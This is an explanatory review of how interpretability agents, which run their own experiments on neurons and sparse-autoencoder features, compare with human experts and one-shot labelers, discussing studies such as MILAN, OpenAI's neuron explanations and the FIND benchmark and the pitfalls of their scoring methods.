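# Interpretability agents compared with human experts and one-shot labelers

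## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison fair?

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on part of a neural network to work out what that part computes, revising its explanation as results come in. Researchers at first explained these parts mostly by hand, then began using language models to write explanations in a single pass from a fixed set of examples. From 2023, some also let the model run its own tests. Several studies have since compared such agents with people or single-pass labelers on the same material. An agent may win for reasons other than its experiments, such as a stronger language model, better starting information or a scoring rule that favors it.

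### What there is to explain

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers, and it "fires" on an input when its activation is high. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as stripes. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated concepts, such as trains and musical instruments.

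Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe briefly, so researchers often study sparse-autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of them active at a time. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the encoder turns a list of activations x into f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) and the decoder rebuilds x as x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and a sparse f, in which typically fewer than 1% of the entries are nonzero. Each entry of f is one feature. One feature might fire on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", another on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". A single autoencoder commonly has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and none comes with a correct explanation.

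A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits made of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons. Explaining a circuit means stating what each component does for the task and grouping the components that share a role.

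The target, meaning the thing to be explained, can be any of these. It can also be an artificial function or a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model on purpose. A planted target is one that researchers built or trained so that they know the correct explanation in advance.

### The three explainers

A one-shot labeler writes an explanation in a single pass from evidence fixed in advance. The evidence is usually the top-activating examples, which are the dataset inputs that produce the target's highest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the common method, in which researchers collect texts together with the target's activations and ask a larger model to find the pattern. MILAN, a captioning model trained on human annotations, does the same for images. In *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), the labeler also receives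 texts that do not activate the target, in a pool equal in size to the pool of texts that do, and has to describe what only the activating texts have. A one-shot labeler may even receive experimental results, as long as somebody else chose the experiments, but it cannot request more examples after forming a hypothesis.

A human expert is a person with interpretability experience who explains a target. Some studies also use crowd workers and contractors as labelers or judges, but results from these workers are not a substitute for results from experts.

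An interpretability agent chooses its own experiments. It consists of a backbone model, the language model that does the reasoning, and a set of tools that the backbone can call. The instructions that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, wrote for MAIA, an agent that studies vision models, lay out the whole loop:

1. Look at the evidence. MAIA often begins with a tool that returns the 15 images from a large photograph collection on which the neuron fires most strongly, with the responsible region of each image highlighted.
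2. List hypotheses. The instructions ask for several at once, general and specific, including combinations such as "dogs OR cars OR birds".
3. Choose inputs. The agent writes a short program that generates new images from text descriptions, or that edits an image in one respect and leaves the rest alone.
4. Read the activations. The program passes the images to the neuron and returns a number and a highlighted region for each.
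5. Revise. The agent updates its list in the light of the results and designs the next experiment.
6. Stop. MAIA is to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, and then to write a description and a short label.

Agents differ most in the last step, deciding when to stop. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, makes the agent conclude after 25 rounds. FeatureExplainer, the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), tests each hypothesis on 12 inputs that should make the feature fire and 12 matched inputs that should not. It runs for a fixed number of rounds, e.g. five, or stops early once the leading hypothesis is stable and no new counterexamples turn up. A stopping rule based on confidence alone is risky because an agent can become confident after a single striking result and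 never run the test that would have refuted its hypothesis.

### An invented example: the dog and the leash

Suppose a neuron in a vision model fires for a dog only when a leash is also in the picture. This example and its numbers are invented, but Rott Shaham and colleagues built an artificial neuron of this type as one of their planted targets. The 15 photographs that activate the neuron most all show dogs on leashes, so "dogs", "leashes" and "dogs on leashes" fit them equally well as explanations.

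An agent can take one of the photographs and edit it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of activations across the edited versions.

| Image | "dogs" predicts | "leashes" predicts | "dogs on leashes" predicts | Activation (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: a dog on a leash | high | high | high | 9.1 |
| Plain background in place of the leash | high | low | low | 0.4 |
| A cat in place of the dog, leash kept | low | high | low | 0.3 |
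| A cat in place of the dog, no leash | low | low | low | 0.2 |

The unleashed dog rules out "dogs", and the leashed cat rules out "leashes". The agent needs both edits, because the first alone would leave "leashes" and "dogs on leashes" as possibilities, and the second alone would leave "dogs" and "dogs on leashes". The last row is a control to check that the editing itself does not activate the neuron.

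A careful agent would also try a dog sitting next to a coiled leash. If the neuron fires, "dogs on leashes" is slightly wrong too, because the leash only needs to be somewhere in the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues' artificial neuron works this way. If both concepts are present, it returns the activation for the first, whether or not the two are attached.

The edits must also succeed. Image-editing models sometimes fail to replace the intended object, or change too much of the scene. If the leash is still there after the edit, the activation stays high and the agent wrongly concludes that the neuron responds to dogs in general. The agent therefore has to inspect the edited image as well as the activation.

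A labeler that sees only the 15 photographs cannot learn any of this, however intelligent it is, because every photograph shows both a dog and a leash. It may well write "dogs on leashes", the fullest description of what it sees, and be right. But it would write the same for a neuron that fires for every dog and whose top examples happened to come from a collection of street scenes. Adding examples that do not activate the neuron would help if they included an unleashed dog. A random pool of them will mostly contain buildings, food and landscapes, which fit none of the three explanations and so cannot distinguish between them. An agent can search for the examples it needs, such as a photograph of an unleashed dog.

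### What has to be equal

A study can attribute a difference between two explainers to experimentation only if both explain the same targets and have the same backbone model, starting information and tools.

Targets vary greatly in difficulty. A neuron for stripes is obvious from its top-activating examples, so experiments add little, but the dog-and-leash neuron isn't obvious from its examples. Because expert time is scarce, people often explain only a fraction of the targets that an agent explains. A fair comparison uses the agent's score on only the targets that people also explained.

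An agent's backbone, the language model it runs on, matters because a newer model may write better explanations from the same evidence. If an agent built on a large general model outscores MILAN, an older and much more specialised captioner, it might do so only because of its model. Haklay and colleagues avoid this problem by running both their agent and their one-shot labeler on Claude Opus 4.1. The problem can also arise when an agent is compared with its successor. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which builds on MAIA but can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas MAIA's original code used GPT-4V. SAIA also writes and displays experiments differently. If it outscores the original MAIA, we cannot tell from the comparison which of these changes was responsible.

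Either side can gain an advantage from the information it starts with. A labeler with good top-activating examples already knows roughly what the target responds to, whereas an agent that starts with nothing has to find relevant inputs before it can test anything precise. An informative comparison tests the same underlying model under three conditions: examples alone, experiments alone, and experiments that start from the examples. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of artificial functions, used this design. The difference between the first and third conditions is the best estimate of what experimenting adds. An agent such as FeatureExplainer can also start from an explanation written by another method, in which case only the improvement over that explanation should be credited to the agent.

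A study can give an agent and a person the same tools, for example by having both write programs with the same library. If the agent can edit images while the person has only a page of examples, the study measures the value of image editing. An agent and a one-shot labeler cannot have exactly the same tools, because the study is testing tool use. But it can still give both the same form of evidence, e.g. by showing both the highlighted regions and the activation values.

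People also need enough time. In the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five top-activating images for each of two neurons, described what the neurons responded to and then predicted activation scores for further images. The session took 25 minutes on average, even though participants could not run experiments. At that pace, one person would need about 3,400 hours to cover an autoencoder with 16,384 features. A person who hurries through a long list of targets will do worse than the same person with an hour for each, so a win over people means little unless the study reports how long they had. Comparisons with one-shot labelers have a similar problem, because an agent makes many calls to its backbone and a labeler makes only one. A strict test would let the labeler write several explanations and keep the best.

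### Three ways to score an explanation

With a planted target, researchers can score an explanation against the known answer. In the invented example, the correct answer is "a dog, provided a leash is present", so "dogs" is wrong no matter who wrote it. This is the only method that measures absolute accuracy, but a human or model must still judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. Schwettmann and colleagues make that judgement more exact by giving a judge model the explanation and asking which of three candidate inputs or input-output pairs fits it. They found that this detects small differences, such as "transportation" against "road transportation", better than comparing the wordings directly. The larger weakness is that planted targets may be unlike real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the detector behind their artificial neurons cannot imitate edge detection, or a response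 to the radial pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels, and trained networks contain neurons of both sorts. A good result on planted targets therefore shows that an explainer can recover that kind of answer, but not that it would do as well on a trained network.

When nobody knows the correct explanation, a study can use a predictive score, which measures how well an explanation predicts a target's activations on inputs that the explainer did not use. In the oldest version for language models, a judge model uses the explanation to predict the activation on each word of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Two versions that take less compute are now common. In detection, the judge uses the explanation to pick out the texts on which the target fires. In fuzzing, it picks out the texts in which the marked words are the ones that caused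 the target to fire.

The result then depends on the test inputs. If a detection test for the dog-and-leash neuron uses ten photographs of leashed dogs and ten random photographs that show neither dogs nor leashes, a judge that applies each explanation faithfully scores 20 out of 20 with "dogs", "leashes" and "dogs on leashes". The agent's experiments then appear to add nothing. If photographs of five unleashed dogs and five leashed cats replace the random ones, "dogs" and "leashes" each fall to 15, while "dogs on leashes" stays at 20. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They rank success on such hard negatives and counterexamples above success on ordinary unseen examples, and rank a label that rests only on selected activating examples lowest. In the published version of the MAIA study, Rott Shaham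 and colleagues use another safeguard. They pool the test prompts that come from all the competing explanations, so an explanation that misses half of what a neuron responds to can fail on prompts from a rival explanation.

Predictive scores have other limits. Kim and colleagues point out that language models often both write and grade the explanations, that different scores can disagree about the same explanation, and that a low score may reflect an incoherent feature as easily as a bad description. An agent can also gain an unfair advantage if it revises its explanation using the same scores that later decide the comparison. FeatureExplainer, for instance, uses detection and fuzzing inside its loop, so a fair final test needs at least fresh inputs and preferably a different score. Predicting activations also tests only whether an explanation captures what makes a target fire. *From Input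 to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on words about cats but pushes the model towards words such as "cute" and "lovely", so the label "cats" would predict its activations well but leave out its effect.

The remaining method scores an agent's explanation by its agreement with one that human experts have published. This allows tests on real circuits, which have no answer key, and can show that an agent reaches the same conclusions as experts. It cannot show that the agent did better, because a perfect match gets the highest score and an agent that corrects a mistake in the published explanation loses points. Haklay and colleagues report cases in which their systems' explanations were more accurate than the published ones. Agreement is also weak evidence that the agent reached its explanation by experiment, because the paper may have been in its underlying model's training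 data, or the model may guess the usual answer from the task. An agent can outscore a person only under the other two methods, which score explanations against a known answer or the target's activations.

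## How good are labels written only from top-activating examples?

An interpretability agent can improve on a one-shot label only where that label is wrong or incomplete, so the room for improvement depends on how good labels from top-activating examples already are. MILAN, a system for vision models, popularised such labels in 2022, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* extended the idea to text a year later. MILAN was trained on human captions, and OpenAI compared its explanations with ones written by people.

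### Captions for vision neurons

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which represents a neuron by the 15 images in a dataset that activate it most. A mask on each image marks the regions where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. MILAN then writes one caption describing what the marked regions have in common.

Crowd workers supplied the training data. The researchers took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and showed each neuron's images to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described what the marked regions shared, which produced 60,000 descriptions. From these the researchers trained one model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the image set E, and another to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would write d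 for any neuron at all. Out of a shortlist of likely captions, MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The second term favors captions that are specific to the neuron. Suppose a neuron's images show grass with animals nearby. To use invented numbers, say "animals" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the first caption scores −1.70 and the second −1.14, so MILAN chooses the second even though people would write it slightly less often for these images. The study describes a real neuron like this, which fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone.

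The researchers tested MILAN on networks left out of its training, comparing its captions with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. On an AlexNet trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, MILAN scored 0.38. The same captioner without the second term scored 0.34, and an older method that assigns each neuron a single concept scored 0.24. On another network, the second term added only 0.01. Some captions were plainly wrong. For example, MILAN called brass instruments noodle dishes.

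These scores measure agreement with people who saw the same 15 images. If every image shows a dog on a leash, MILAN and the workers can all write "dogs" and be wrong about the neuron. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* treats the test as a sanity check on the trained models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron labels, adds that MILAN's need for a specially collected dataset limits its use on other tasks. Both points matter when later studies use MILAN as the baseline for an agent such as MAIA.

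### Explain, simulate, correlate

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4, a general language model, instead of a specially trained captioner to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL (a token is a word or a piece of one) and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number beside each token representing the neuron's activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation.

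The team scored each explanation with the oldest form of predictive score. GPT-4 used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activations on new excerpts, and the score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and simulated activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Scale doesn't matter, so doubling every simulated value would leave the score unchanged.

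Take an invented neuron that fires on "Wednesday" but on no other day, and suppose its label is "days of the week". The simulator predicts a high activation for any day:

| | We | meet | on | Wednesday | night | We | meet | on | Thursday | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

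On the first five tokens, the numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(48 × 80), or about 62, so the label scores 0.97. On all ten tokens, the numerator is still 60, but the denominator rises to √(58 × 160), or about 96, and the score falls to 0.62. The label is equally wrong in both cases, but it gets a near-perfect score when the test text contains no other day of the week.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and said that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, but under 1% of the total, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. A low score can mean that the explanation is bad or that no short explanation exists.

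The layout of the evidence also affected the scores. GPT-4 had received its excerpts as long lists of tokens and activations, which Lee and colleagues thought hard to follow. They tried a plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. On randomly chosen neurons, this raised the average score of the older GPT-3.5 from 0.096 to 0.125, about the same as the 0.121 that GPT-4 reached with the original layout. GPT-4 barely improved, to 0.124. These scores are comparable only with one another, because Lee and colleagues used a weaker simulator than OpenAI's. For GPT-3.5, the new layout raised the score about as much as switching to GPT-4 would have. If a study compares an agent with a one-shot labeler that was given a poorly laid-out prompt, some of the agent's apparent advantage could therefore come from the prompt rather than from the agent's experiments.

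### People against GPT-4 in 2023

In May 2023, when GPT-4 was two months old, OpenAI reported that its explanations were worse than those that people wrote. According to the contributions statement by Bills and colleagues, these people were contractors; researchers had supplied earlier baselines. The result therefore compares GPT-4 with paid workers, not human experts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later reported that language models' explanations of sparse-autoencoder features resembled those that people found. This suggests the gap had narrowed, though similar explanations can both be wrong.

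In an early experiment in the same project, OpenAI had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to an explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the results. The revised explanations scored higher. This procedure was fixed, but it had the main parts of an agent's loop. OpenAI said it would ultimately like models to form, test and iterate on hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would.

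Neither result is strong evidence about current systems, because both came from a single model generation and depended on the simulation score, which turned out to miss a common kind of error.

### How the best-scoring labels did in a direct test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else.

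An explanation can be too broad or too narrow, so the researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each into a sentence. If the neuron does not fire on one of them, the explanation is too broad. For the second set, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that make the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covers them. If it does not cover one of these passages, it is too narrow. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

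On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the sentences its explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the sentences on which the neuron fired (recall). The average F1, which combines the two, was 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday", much like the Wednesday neuron above. Another, labeled "color-related words", did not fire on "magenta".

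The explanations' excess breadth is a more serious finding than the passages they missed, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This rule makes the recall figure harsh, since OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations account for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior, and many of the missed passages may have produced weak activations. The same rule makes the precision test easy to pass, because even the faintest response counts, yet more than a third of the sentences the explanations covered produced no activation.

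They also show how an explanation with these faults can score so well. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" can expose the error. If a share n of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or roughly 5n when n is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the test misses the error 99.5% of the time. A test that sampled directly from what the explanation covers would expose the error at once, because half its sentences would mention 2001.

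Within the group, explanations with higher original scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow weakens any correlation, so the score could still be useful over the full range of neurons.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons for the concepts in their labels. For a neuron with a label about years, they could give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, its answer should change accordingly. They found no evidence that the model uses the neurons this way. However, a network may spread a concept over many neurons, so changing one might have little effect even if its label correctly describes the inputs that activate it.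 The result is therefore evidence against the labels as explanations of what the neurons do, but much weaker evidence against them as descriptions of when the neurons fire.

### Labels that miss the effect on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, studied this gap between what triggers a feature and how the feature affects the model's output, using about 12,000 neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in four language models. They compared labels from top-activating examples with labels from two methods that use no activating examples. The first method multiplies the feature's direction inside the model by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words, and gives the labeler the highest- and lowest-scoring words. The second artificially raises the feature's activation and gives the labeler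 the words whose scores change most.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, they raised the feature's activation while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same for two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

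Labels written only from top-activating examples did better than two alternatives on the input test but worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed the input test 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% and 74% for the alternatives. For one group of features in Gemma 2, they passed the output test 49.2% of the time, against 56.5% and 54.9%. Giving a labeler both the activating texts and the effect on the model's output usually worked best. For example, one feature's activating texts were about business and competition, but raising the feature made the model write about war. A labeler needs both facts to see that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

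The 85.6% result is consistent with the errors that Huang and colleagues found. A label passes the input test if its five sentences activate the feature more on average than five unrelated ones, so a single strong activation can be enough to pass. For example, the label "days of the week" would probably pass for the Wednesday neuron.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested labels from Transluce, a research organisation whose system wrote several labels from the activating examples and kept the one with the best simulation score. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, about four percentage points more than single labels. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets of labels came from different pipelines. But selection needs no new experiments on the target, so an agent should have to beat this result.

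### Judging labels on more than the top images

Human judges can also miss the errors that the simulation score misses. In the usual crowdsourced evaluation, workers see a neuron's top-activating images next to a label and rate how well the label matches them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this tests only whether the label fits the strongest activations. Workers never see images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

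Expert judges face a similar difficulty. Lee and colleagues thought the task unsuitable for crowd workers, so five of them rated the explanations themselves, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They gave GPT-4's explanations between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5, but neurons from the same group had average simulation scores of only about 0.22. The weak simulator probably accounts for part of this discrepancy, but an explanation may also look better beside a display of activations than when someone has to use it to predict new activations.

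Oikarinen and colleagues instead asked workers whether the labelled concept appears in an image, and correlated their answers with the neuron's activations over the whole range. Labelling every image in the dataset this way would cost around $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Errors are also a problem because most concepts are rare. In an early trial, workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time even for clear concepts such as lizards. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, workers with that error rate would report about 130 false sightings for every real one.

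Their solution was to show workers mostly the informative images, which they found with an image-recognition model that takes little compute. They then combined several workers' answers with Bayes' rule, which discounts an unlikely sighting until enough workers confirm it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the revised version of the study, used three workers and 180 images per neuron, at about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and explanation. The expected error in each correlation is 20 to 25%, which is acceptable for ranking methods over many neurons but too large to settle a disagreement about one label.

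Linear Explanations did best overall in the 2025 version. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It beat recent methods based on large language models, a category in which Oikarinen and colleagues place MAIA. The scoring rule may have helped it, because the weighted sum predicts a higher activation for dogs than for cats, whereas the phrase "dogs and cats" predicts the same for both, and this extra detail can improve the correlation score. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the most elaborate method writes the most accurate labels.

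### Adding low-activation images and interventions

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence they gave to a single model, GPT-5.6-Terra. They chose 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features for each combination of four image collections and two vision models. For each feature, GPT-5.6-Terra saw some evidence, then five pairs of new images, and had to pick the image in each pair that activated the feature more. The vision model represented the two images similarly, but they differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature, so a vague idea of the feature helped little. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

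The evidence was either a label that GPT-5.6-Terra wrote from the top images or the images themselves. Some conditions added images with low activations. Others added interventions, in which the researchers weakened or strengthened the feature inside the vision model and used a separate network to turn the result back into an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3, one of the vision models. The last column is the average over all eight combinations.

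| Evidence | NABirds (birds) | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet (general) | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

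Adding low-activation images raised the average by about five points, and then adding interventions raised it by one more. So most of the improvement came from evidence that a one-shot labeler could receive in advance. When an agent beats a labeler that saw only top-activating images, much of its lead may come from also seeing images that do not activate the target.

Interventions could add more than this result suggests. Gu and colleagues found that, for the type of feature in this test, the edits moved the activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The interventions also followed a fixed procedure, so GPT-5.6-Terra could not request the specific edit that would have settled an ambiguity. In individual cases, the edited images were informative. One feature's top and low-activation images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a certain tail pose or a bird in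 flight. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail turned white and the rest of the bird stayed much the same.

### Where top examples suffice and where they mislead

Top examples are usually enough to label a target that responds to one broad, familiar category, but researchers need the least help with such targets. On ImageNet, whose categories are coarse, a written label alone reached 74.1% for DINOv3. Adding low-activation images to the top images gained only about two points there, compared with six or seven on the bird collections. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 language-model neurons with the highest simulation scores were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI described most of its well-explained neurons as not very interesting.

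Labels written only from top-activating examples tend to be too broad when the target picks out one member of a family, such as a single day or year. If all five examples contain "Wednesday", nothing in them rules out "Thursday", so the labeler may write "days of the week". This error is easy to catch by checking the target's activations on "Thursday", which is common in ordinary text.

Polysemantic targets cause the opposite error. If a neuron's activation reaches 9 on trains and 5 on musical instruments, its 15 top images may all show trains, and even a skilled labeler would then miss the instruments. Examples from the middle of the activation range would reveal them. A labeler can also omit a concept when both are visible. For example, MILAN's label for a neuron that fired on dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

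Other targets can't be labeled from activating examples alone. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that fires on periods might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The activating examples would look identical either way. Some sparse-autoencoder features, called dead features, have no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activate some of these features by using labels based on a feature's effect on the output.

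Experiments have the clearest advantage when two properties always occur together in the available data, as the dog and the leash did. If every white-tailed bird in a collection is also in flight, someone has to make a picture of a white-tailed bird on a branch, or change the feature directly and see what happens to the tail, to find out which property the feature represents.

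## Does experimenting help when the right answer is known?

Planted targets give the cleanest test of whether experiments make an agent's explanations more accurate, because researchers know the right explanation in advance. FIND (Schwettmann et al., NeurIPS 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 artificial functions. On some of these functions, the same language models worked as agents, as one-shot labelers with ten fixed examples, and as agents that started from those ten examples. On one kind of function, GPT-4 did far worse when it had to find its own inputs than when it received the examples. Experimenting clearly helped it only on another kind, and only when it started from the examples.

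### How FIND works

FIND contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 275 on words. An explainer can enter an input and read the output but cannot see the code. Only the word functions were used in all three conditions.

Of these, 200 imitate a neuron that fires on a concept. Schwettmann and colleagues call them entity functions. Most respond to a single concept, e.g. road transport, Greek mythology or *The New York Times*, and 60 respond to either of two. Behind each function is Vicuna-13B, an open language model, with instructions to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function returns

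s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to answering 1 and 0. An output near 1 therefore means that Vicuna considers the word related.

The known answers are not perfect. Words that people had listed for a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words listed for other concepts scored 0.08. But the function for hiking averaged only 0.38 on the words listed for hiking, so an agent that tested it carefully could reasonably conclude that it responds to something narrower.

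The other 75 word functions, called relation functions, apply a factual rule, such as turning a country into its capital or a gemstone into its color. There are 25 rules, and each also appears in two versions with an exception. For example, one version of the capital rule returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

Schwettmann and colleagues use what they call a unit test, in which a judge model chooses which of three options matches an explanation. One option comes from the target function and two come from other functions of the same type, chosen at random. For the explanation "maps countries to their capitals", the options might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For an entity function, the options are three words. Each function has ten trials, and guessing would score 0.33. Given the true descriptions, the judge scored 0.98 on entity functions and almost 1.00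 on relations.

No people wrote explanations in this study, so FIND can compare experimenting with relying on fixed examples, but not an agent with a human expert. People listed words for the concepts, and crowd workers checked the judge by doing its task on a sample of the word functions. The crowd workers' scores for individual functions correlated with the judge's at about 0.9.

### The road transport session

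One of the published sessions shows GPT-4 working alone on the function for road transport. It sent four queries, 25 words in total.

| Query | Words with a clear response | Words near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

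GPT-4 first queried a handful of everyday words, which happened to include "car". It then tried four emotions and two more vehicles. The bicycle scored moderately and the airplane scored almost nothing, so GPT-4 guessed that the function had to do with transport. In its third query, it compared land vehicles with a boat and with ways of moving without a vehicle. After "bus" scored high, GPT-4 narrowed its guess to ground transport and checked it against vehicles that travel by air, under water and in space. It concluded that the function is "selective for ground transportation vehicles".

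This is close, but the results supported a more precise description. A train is a ground vehicle but scored only 0.13, which suggests that the function is specific to roads. GPT-4 did not test this further with "tram" or "subway". It also did not try "highway" or "traffic light", which would have shown whether the function responds only to vehicles or to road transport in general.

The unit test would rarely detect the difference, because it can do so only when the wrong options are close enough to the right one. Suppose five of the other 139 single-concept functions also concern transport, such as rail and air transport. If the judge's two wrong options come from random functions among the 139, at least one will concern transport only about 7% of the time. In the other trials, the wrong options might be "Athena" and "skiing", and a judge with any description of transport can pick the right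 word. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test is forgiving of vague descriptions.

### Three conditions and four backbones

The table gives each backbone's average unit-test score in the three conditions.

| Functions | Backbone | Agent alone | Examples only | Agent with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Entities | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
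| Entities | Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Entities | Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Relations | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Relations | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Relations | Llama-2-70b | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Relations | Llama-2-13b | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Schwettmann and colleagues call the examples-only condition "MILAN", but it is a prompted language model, not the image captioner of that name. The scores therefore don't show how an agent would compare with the real MILAN.

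Schwettmann and colleagues claim in their introduction that agents outperform non-interactive methods. The table contradicts this for agents working alone on entity functions, where all four backbones scored 0.20 to 0.42 lower than they did with ten fixed examples. GPT-4 scored 0.56, which a judge would get by knowing the answer in a third of the trials and guessing in the rest. On relations, GPT-4 working alone scored 0.04 higher than with fixed examples, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 lower. They call the rise from 0.56 to 0.89 a small improvement, although it is nearly twice the largest gain that experiments produced in the table.

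The claim fits the results better if it refers to agents that started from the examples, but it still rests largely on GPT-4's rise from 0.74 to 0.92 on relations. In the other seven comparisons, adding experiments to the examples changed the score by between −0.03 and +0.07, with an average change of 0.02. Two or three of the 75 relation functions could account for a difference of 0.03. The claim also can't be extended to numbers and strings, because Schwettmann and colleagues tested only unaided agents on those functions.

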